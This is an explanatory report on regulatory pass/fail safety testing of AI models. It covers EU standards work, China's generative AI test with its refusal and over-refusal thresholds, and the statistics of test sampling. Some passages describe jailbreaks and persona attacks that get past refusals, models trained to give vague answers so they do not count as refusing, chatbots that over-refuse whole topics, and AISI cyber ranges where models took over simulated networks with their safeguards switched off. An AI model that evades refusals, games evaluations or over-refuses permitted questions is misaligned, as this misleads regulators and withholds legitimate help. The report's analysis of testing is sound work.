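CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical products, set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first formal request in 2023 and replaced it in 2025. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* ties the committee's work to the requirements for high-risk systems, so JTC 21 is not writing harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

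In February 2025 the European Commission reviewed all the drafts of the standards for high-risk AI systems and found problems with their structure, scope and level of technical detail. It also decided that ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard, could not be used for the Act's rule on quality management, because it has a different concept of risk and overall objective.

JTC 21 therefore prepared a new standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). As with toy standards, it carries no presumption of conformity until its reference appears in the Official Journal. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers a provider's organisation, not the safety of a particular system.

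By October 2025, the delays were serious enough for CEN and CENELEC to adopt emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the standards bodies could skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. This saves time, but a flaw that a consumer group spots during the enquiry may remain in the published standard. The bodies hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

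Legislators postponed the high-risk duties as well. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before most of those duties were due to start. AKOS gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as some in education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
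| AI in products under existing safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council partly blame the late standards, along with slow preparations by national authorities, for making compliance harder than expected. The duties for general-purpose models started on time because they did not depend on standards. A mandatory test for models would involve the same trade-off. Lawmakers can wait for a detailed test, which may take years to write, or start without one and leave the details to developers.

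MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying standards for models so that it can try out the Code first. There is a good argument for waiting, because a premature standard could give developers a presumption of conformity for passing a poor test. In the meantime, though, Article 55 requires "standardised protocols", and no European standards body has been asked to write them.

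### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group objected that the public could not see the committee's minutes or find out who its experts worked for, and that big technology companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

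The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no list of the experts' employers. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey doesn't settle the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the group had specifically asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

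The two sides also disagreed about the 2024 court ruling that gave the public access to finished harmonised standards. The Commission argued that the ruling does not apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. Anjinho answered in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the court had taken no position on such documents.

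The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission held the standards bodies to account and would review the substance of the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness. The Commission can therefore reject a bad standard, but the public still cannot know whether the expert who proposed a lenient clause works for a company that would benefit from it.

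### Would a standard for models contain a number?

The Ombudsman expected the committee to make value judgements, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to avoid the hardest ones. They illustrate the problem with an app said to detect skin cancer with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always returned "no melanoma" could be about as accurate. Somebody has to choose a better measure, weigh missed cancers against false alarms, pick representative test data and decide what score is good enough.

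JTC 21 is drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues predict that it will specify how providers should choose and check a measure and what they should document, but will leave providers, and eventually enforcement agencies, to decide what level is acceptable. They argue that European standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions, that AI has too many uses for a single threshold, and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. International standards on software testing and machine learning also focus on procedure.

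Standards bodies do set numbers for other products. CEN chose 90 newtons for the bear's eye, and Chinese standard-setters have adopted numerical thresholds for generative AI. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should have reproducible tests, objectively verifiable compliance and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that let each provider pick its own pass mark would have trouble meeting those criteria.

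The argument about accuracy does not apply directly to general-purpose models, because the Act's accuracy requirement covers only high-risk systems. A model's many uses are a strong reason not to set one accuracy score for both writing poems and summarising contracts. They are a weaker reason not to set a threshold for the dangers in the Code, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whichever company's chatbot provides them.

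The lack of scientific agreement is a bigger obstacle. Anterola and colleagues could not justify any number for biological weapons, and a committee would face the same limited evidence. Chris Canal, who heads the AI testing firm EquiStamp and has worked with the EU and UK governments, described the European approach in Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. He said researchers start with a specific threat, measure how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, and base thresholds on peer-reviewed science before putting them into policy. This work may eventually provide the missing evidence.

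Better evidence won't settle whether fifteen dangerous answers in 300 are tolerable. Standards committees are reluctant to answer such questions, and the Code, which was not written by a standards committee, also leaves the limit to developers. One solution would be for a committee to write the test procedure and for elected legislators or the Commission to set the pass mark. The Commission could do this through common specifications, but only after requesting a standard and not receiving an adequate one. It has not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models, and in February 2026 it had no plans for common specifications under the AI Act.

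## Does any government already make AI models pass a test?

China does, at least for public chatbots and other public generative AI services. Before launch, a company has to test its model against fixed percentage pass marks and file the results, and officials then run their own tests. Much of the testing concerns politics, which makes China an awkward example of a safety test, but it appears to be the only country whose system has such pass marks.

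### From a broad rule to exact numbers

The system began with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), seven national authorities jointly issued the measures, which cover services for the public but not research or internal use.

The measures are binding but abstract. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot or image generator.

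TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set the pass marks in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It published this technical document (TC260-003) about seven months after the government issued the measures. A national standard with the same main pass marks, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its official text is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it.

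This is much like the European method, in which the law states a broad requirement and a committee writes the test. The Chinese committee worked far faster than its European counterpart, but its job was narrower because most of its test concerns what a model writes.

The national standard is also officially voluntary ("recommended"), but it may bind companies in practice because it describes the documents they have to file, according to *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

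### The test, number by number

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of core socialist values, which include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or health
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or harm to someone's health
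- two failures that matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical advice, namely inaccurate and unhelpful content

The company writes its own bank of test questions about these risks, draws a random sample, and checks the model's answers. It also checks the model's training data.

| Check | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the risks |
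| Safe answers, judged by software | The same bank | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, judged by people | – | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | – | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |

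The refusal test has the same sample and pass mark as the invented chatbot test. It covers the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups.

Companies must also check each source of training data, such as a website, before they collect from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use that source. They need a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they should update weekly. They should update the question banks monthly, because what is forbidden keeps changing.

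The 90% mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, but this is less lenient than it looks because the mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has removed or replaced an answer. The standard also requires further monitoring once the service is running.

The marks are also averaged over all the risks, so a chatbot can pass while failing every question about one of them. A question bank of the minimum size, 2,000 questions, needs only 20 about harm to people's physical or mental health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these, and a chatbot could fail all ten and still score 99%. In the refusal test, if 20 of the 500 questions concern subversion, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96% and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this but would require larger samples.

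The two refusal limits have a weaker status than the 90% mark. TC260-003 listed them as requirements, but the national standard moved them to an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference" and kept the 90% mark in the main text.

### Why the test limits refusals

As in the invented test, a chatbot could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. It would probably also do well on the 90% test, since refusals rarely contain anything forbidden. But it would still fail, because a chatbot may refuse at most 5% of permitted questions.

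The permitted questions are deliberately close to the forbidden ones. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot might have to refuse to draft a call to overthrow the government but still explain how the National People's Congress works. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "government" would pass the half of the test that requires refusals but fail the half that requires answers.

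According to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, the regulator limits refusals to stop chatbots from evading all political topics. As quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, the Financial Times reported in July 2024 that some companies had their models reject every question about Xi. The newspaper described the limit as 5% of all questions put to a model, but the standard applies it only to questions the model should answer.

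A company can meet the limit on refusals by training its model to give vague answers, because a bland reply that leaves out the main fact doesn't count as a refusal.

### Filing, and a second test behind closed doors

The company may run all these checks itself or hire an outside agency. Industry insiders cited by Bit Wise said almost no companies hired one in 2024. Under TC260-003, three senior people, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house report. ISO/IEC would class this as a supplier's declaration, like the one a European toymaker signs.

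The company then has to file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and separately file the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise in 2024 that the first filing was largely a formality and the second was much harder. For the second, the company submits documents including its self-assessment, keyword list and test questions, and opens test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch. Some of the lawyers had heard that the CAC outsources this work to other bodies, but could not name them.

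Officials have not published a pass mark for their test. If they are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, so no company formally fails, though some may repeat the process for a long time. An employee in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that a CAC team came to the company's office to do the audit. The company did not pass at first, and the officials didn't clearly explain why, so it asked its peers and guessed. It passed on the second attempt, after months.

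NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial offices often ask for more than the standard requires. It recommends a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of 97%. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), reported that companies were preparing 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many firms merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, sets out both views, and the interviews mostly support Sheehan. An earlier rule for recommendation algorithms let companies file up to ten working days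 after launch, but officials now see a chatbot before launch and can keep it offline.

The register held 302 services at the end of 2024 and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of recent filings from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they run on a model already filed by someone else. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the agency can calculate a failure rate.

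### What the test leaves out

The test has no questions about the dangers that worry most AI safety researchers. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to make biological and chemical weapons, but included no tests for these. Bit Wise points out that the 2024 draft of the national standard dropped that sentence. The final standard's list of 31 risks has no separate entry for weapons or hacking. The standard also has no tests for dangerous capabilities, so a model that could hack a bank would pass if it answered the test questions acceptably.

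The question banks do not require testers to trick the model either. A chatbot that refuses a blunt question may answer the same question when a user claims to be doing research, and the standard's sampling would miss this. (It does require companies to watch for malicious inputs after launch.)

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the system does not cover agents at all. This is a growing gap, because an agent can take harmful actions even when the text it produces is harmless.

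The rules also apply to the service, not the model. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* put political questions to four Chinese chatbots, comparing their regulated Chinese platforms with versions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Censorship is lighter on Hugging Face, and the filing does not guarantee the behaviour of a version downloaded from there.

### Has it changed the models?

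China's test has probably changed how models answer political questions, though nobody has isolated its effect. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, three Chinese models released after the 2023 measures took effect refused between 32% and 60% of the time. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released earlier, refused 10% of the time, and no foreign model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

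There are other possible explanations. ChatGLM may have been more open because it came out of a university. Training data may also shape models' answers. A study in *Nature*, reported by Fortune (2026), found that Chinese state media gets into AI training data and can influence how models, apparently including American ones, answer questions about China.

Pan and Xu tried to test the rival explanations. The language of the question mattered much less than the country where a company built the model, which suggests that Chinese training data isn't the whole cause. The gap also shrank on less sensitive topics, whereas models that were simply worse should have refused many harmless questions too. Pan and Xu warn that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference. Even if regulation did cause it, the cause might be China's wider censorship system, under which companies can be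 fined or closed, rather than the test.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. A limit on refusals could encourage false answers, though the study did not examine this.

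A second experiment followed the standard more closely. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, tested 20 models on 2,303 questions in Chinese, including 203 of their own about China's constitution. Chinese models complied more often than foreign ones, and most of the gap came from the questions on ideology and the constitution. But five of the eleven foreign models also reached the threshold, including versions of Claude and GPT. Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3.

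The foreign companies had presumably not trained their models for a Chinese exam, yet the two groups behaved similarly on commercial questions. Ordinary safety training may therefore be enough to pass much of the non-political part, and the test may have added little there. Some models scored high by refusing many questions, which the team counted as a weakness.

Chinese models were also harder to trick. When the researchers gave the models a dangerous persona and ordered them not to refuse, compliance with the standard fell from 97% to 91% among Chinese models and from 89% to 61% among foreign ones. The standard's question banks do not require this resistance, so it may come from the officials' tests, or from companies' fear of the consequences if a user gets a forbidden answer after launch.

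In the same study, three legal experts marked 249 answers on whether they broke the Chinese rules. Their agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A percentage based on such marking therefore depends partly on judgement, unlike a check of whether a toy fits into a cylinder.

There is also evidence that taking the test has become routine. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a cottage industry of agencies that coach companies through the test. A Beijing tech worker cited by Bit Wise says companies can fake some of the documents, for example by hiding non-compliant training data. In Beijing, officials now offer one-on-one guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*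 (2026).

A quicker process may just mean that companies have learned what officials want. The self-assessment is the part most likely to have become a formality, because the company writes the questions, marks the answers and may use the same questions to improve the model beforehand. The officials' hidden test is harder to prepare for and probably does more to change behaviour.

Filing alone hasn't kept non-compliant AI products off the market. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 such products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and applications on both registers in October.

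Evidence about actual harm is scarce. The studies count refusals and compliant answers, but they do not show whether fewer people in China have suffered from fraud, defamation or bad medical advice since the test began.

### The form and the values

Someone who objects to Chinese censorship can still learn from the test's method, which would work just as well with a different list of risks. The test draws a random sample from a question bank and sets a minimum for refusals and a maximum for over-refusals. Another government could remove harm to the national image from the list, add help with nerve agents, and keep the same sampling and thresholds. Several existing entries, such as terrorism and gender discrimination, would need little change.

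China has also shown that such a scheme is practical. Over a thousand services have been through it in about three years, and Chinese companies have kept releasing competitive models. That weakens the argument that a compulsory test before release would halt an AI industry, though it is little evidence of what the test costs a small company.

The values are harder to remove from the rest of the system. The list includes "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so officials can extend the test without rewriting it. The officials' own test is secret, and companies that don't know why they failed have good reason to censor more than they were asked to. A democratic version would need to tell a company which requirement it failed and by how much, and give it a right of appeal. Officials could do this and still keep the questions secret.

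The numbers have no obvious scientific basis, and the standard contains no reason for choosing 90% over 85% or 99%. The Chinese authorities simply picked a figure, which European standard-setters avoid doing.

### Elsewhere, grades and plans

Other governments and industry groups have built tests without requiring anyone to pass them. In 2022, Singapore launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework with software tools that companies use to check their own systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. It sets no minimum score, so a company that does badly can still sell its product. A later starter kit gives guidance on testing applications built on large language models for problems such as false statements, data leaks and manipulation by hostile prompts.

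MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, released a safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, some of them secret, about hazards including violent crime and weapons of mass destruction, and grades the results on five levels from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades depend on comparing the chatbot with reference systems built from openly available models. A chatbot is graded "good" if it gives unsafe answers about as often as those systems do. This avoids having to decide how much danger is acceptable, but a "good" chatbot is only about as safe as the reference systems. The top grade has a fixed limit of fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000. A regulator could turn any of the grades into a pass mark by banning models below it, but none has.

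South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding but sets no pass mark. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Operators of such systems may have to produce a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. Like the EU's threshold, this one only determines who has duties. Shortly before the law took effect, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the government had also promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines.

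No AI law in force in late 2026 appears to contain a numerical pass mark for a model's safety. China's percentages are in a recommended standard, not in its law, but a Chinese company that ignored them would have little chance of getting its chatbot online.

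## What can a pass/fail test show about an AI model?

A pass shows how a model behaved on the requests in the test. Testers can only infer from this how it will respond to the requests users send later. Statistics can measure how strong that inference is for a simple product sampled at random, but AI models differ from this ideal case in several ways.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester lengthens the invented refusal test to 1,000 requests and the model gets every one right. The model may still fail sometimes, because the test can miss a rare failure. If its true failure rate is p, the model handles any one request correctly with probability 1 − p, and all of n independent requests correctly with probability (1 − p)^n. A higher failure rate therefore makes a perfect score less likely.

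Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all n requests in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is very close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 1,000 requests, the bound is 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

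*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 1%.

A failure rate of 0.3% can still mean many failures. If the 1,000 requests tested whether a chatbot admits to being an AI, and people ask it ten million similar questions a day, it could give up to 30,000 wrong answers a day. Requests for nerve agent instructions are presumably much rarer. With 1,000 of them a day, the model could fail up to three times a day, though even one failure might do great harm. To show that a model fails less than once in ten million requests, a tester would need about 30 million requests without a failure.

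*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the upper bound as a cautious forecast can lead to bad decisions later. A regulator who planned for 30,000 failures a day might ban a useful model that hardly ever fails. A best estimate requires an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test, and assumptions meant to be neutral give different results. If every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected number after a test with no failures is about 10,000 failures a day. Under another common neutral assumption, the Jeffreys prior, it is about 5,000. The paper recommends using whatever information is available, which for AI could include the record of a developer's earlier models.

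### Two ways to get it wrong

The original test has 300 requests and allows 15 failures. It is meant to separate models that fail less than 5% of the time from those that fail more often. With so few requests, a model often gets the wrong result by chance. The table shows the chance of passing this test and each of two alternatives.

| True failure rate | 300 requests, 15 failures allowed | 300 requests, 8 failures allowed | 3,000 requests, 150 failures allowed |
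|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98.0% | 45.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 84.9% | 15.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 56.8% | 3.4% | 52% |
| 6% | 27.9% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 8% | 2.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Under the original test, a model with a true failure rate of 4% meets the requirement but has about a 15% chance of being rejected. A model with a true failure rate of 6% does not meet the requirement but has about a 28% chance of passing. A model that passes with exactly 15 failures could plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 7.6%.

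In a guide for US military testers, *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, Truett (2013) calls the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. A regulator can reduce the consumer's risk by allowing only eight failures, so that the 6% model almost never passes. But the 4% model, which meets the requirement, then fails the test 85% of the time. Developers would have to aim for a failure rate well below 5% to be reasonably sure of passing.

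Only a larger sample reduces both risks. Truett advises testers to choose two failure rates, one that should usually pass and one that should usually fail, and then work out how many trials they need to tell the two rates apart. In Truett's example, distinguishing 10% from 20% takes 86 trials to keep both risks at about 10%. Distinguishing 10% from 15% takes 288 trials.

Repeating a test many times is cheaper with an AI model than with a toy. A computer can send 3,000 requests to a chatbot at low cost, whereas a laboratory that tests whether the eyes come off 3,000 teddy bears has to buy all the bears. Grading can still be expensive if experts have to read every answer.

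A regulator has to judge whether it is worse to pass a bad model or fail a good one, because mathematics doesn't determine this. If the test is for instructions on making a nerve agent, the regulator might accept that some good models have to be retrained and retested. If it is for a minor fault in a useful product, the delay might do more harm than the fault.

### When real use differs from the test

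These calculations assume that each test request is drawn at random from the requests the model will receive in use. Truett points out that the method works only for a task repeated under the same conditions. A factory can come close to meeting these requirements by testing screws pulled at random from a crate, but this is much harder with a chatbot.

Test requests are rarely independent. If a test writer words each of 100 ideas in ten ways to make 1,000 requests, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions of each idea, the test contains only 100 independent trials. If the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3%, not 0.3%.

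Users also write differently from testers. They make typos, switch languages, and ask for something dangerous at the end of a long conversation about something else. A test in tidy English provides little evidence about how a model responds in Swahili. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate models to compare them with one another, whereas the decision to deploy a system depends on how it performs in its setting. A fixed set of questions may rank ten models correctly but still poorly estimate how often any of them will fail in a hospital.

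Attackers cause a bigger problem, because they search for requests that make a model fail, and a random sample only estimates how often it fails on average. Suppose one in a million phrasings of a request for nerve agent instructions gets past a model's refusals. A test of 1,000 random phrasings would miss the problem 99.9% of the time. Once somebody posts a working phrasing online, anyone who wants the instructions can use it, and the failure rate among those people could rise from one in a million to nearly 100%.

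Such a trick is called a jailbreak. OpenAI checks that its model GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and also uses automated attackers to look for weaknesses. A regulator could easily make the check against known jailbreaks a pass/fail test, because it uses a fixed list and gives a clear result. The search for new jailbreaks has no natural end, and finding none in a week doesn't mean that none exist.

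A test result may no longer hold after a model is updated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated network attack with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That difference could be luck, but the later version also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

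For this reason, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) recommends certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model at one point in time. This objection applies most to slow, expensive tests. But a developer could run an automated test of 3,000 requests on every update, much as a toy company must test again after a material change.

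The software and settings around a model also affect the result. In one set of hacking tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), though a criminal with a bigger budget could use more. AISI uses the limit to compare models over time and acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

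A model's behaviour can even depend on who is asking. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends 300 requests for nerve agent instructions from one account looks a lot like such a user. If the company flags the account, the test will measure more cautious behaviour than ordinary customers see. To avoid this, the tester would have to spread the requests over many accounts or get the company to turn off the flagging.

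### Right once or right every time

Tests usually give a model one try at each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this method misses. The Google team wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team gave each question to 18 models several times and scored the results in different ways.

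The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. By that measure, the best model scored 92.4% and the weakest of 12 representative models scored 18.6%. The top five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures were mostly due to inconsistency rather than inability.

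Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The exam is also not a safety test, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Still, the results are good evidence that a model can answer one question correctly and get a barely changed version wrong.

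A test that makes each dangerous request only once can miss a risk, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a dangerous request on each try, independent of the other tries. Someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer, but the same model would score about 99% on the single-try test and pass easily.

A stricter test could send each request ten times and count it as refused only if the model refused every time. Generating ten times as many text answers would still be cheap. The regulator would also have to choose a new pass mark, because a 95% score would be much harder to reach.

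### Eight months of hacking tests

Models may also outgrow a test of dangerous capabilities. AISI's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for models to attack, show how fast this can happen.

Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack that starts with exploring a small company's network and ends with taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. AISI warned at the time that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models.

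By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower". AISI was also running out of hard tasks in its separate set of shorter ones. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, even with the token limit. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted.

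AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose design had been through a security review, with no weakness planted for the model to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps.

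OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The reasoning behind the 3/n calculation can also give a minimum success rate. Twelve successes in 12 runs mean, with 95% confidence, that the model's success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. However, the conditions favoured the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

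In eight months, the best models went from sometimes taking over a weakly defended network to reliably taking over a well-secured one. If a law had named "The Last Ones" as its hacking test in April, the test would probably have been little use for comparing the leading models by December.

A test that models have outgrown can still trigger a duty. A law requiring extra safeguards for any model that solves "The Last Ones" may remain sensible, but the regulator could no longer use the test to tell which models need even stronger safeguards. The duty would also soon apply to more developers. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the leaders, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the leaders' most recent jumps in capability as quickly.

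Refusal tests don't lose their value in the same way. If every model refuses all 300 dangerous requests, and the models haven't seen those requests before, the rule has achieved its aim.

Fresh questions can also help with capability tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new version can again be used to distinguish between models. But a regulator that replaces the questions has to decide whether 39% on the new version indicates as much danger as a given score on the old one.

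Developers don't rely on a single score to judge a model's capabilities. OpenAI treats a model as having "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out this level, and it strengthened its safeguards in response. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it depends on judgement.

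### Which properties suit a simple test?

Simple tests work better for some properties than others. Four criteria help to identify suitable ones:

- The property is observable, so a tester can see from the model's output or actions whether it failed.
- People widely agree on what counts as a failure.
- The check is cheap enough to repeat after every update.
- The test is stable, so that a pass means roughly the same next year as it does now.

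The table applies the criteria to five kinds of behaviour that a regulator might require. A hacking test does poorly on stability, and a new cyber range can take months to build.

| Behaviour | Observable | Widely agreed | Cheap to check | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing clear weapons requests | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Not producing child abuse imagery | Yes | Yes | Only with legal permission | Yes |
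| Disclosing that it is an AI | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying a stop command | Yes, for an agent with a log | Mostly | Yes, in a simulation | Depends on the tools |
| Not deceiving its users | Often not | Only in broad terms | No | No |

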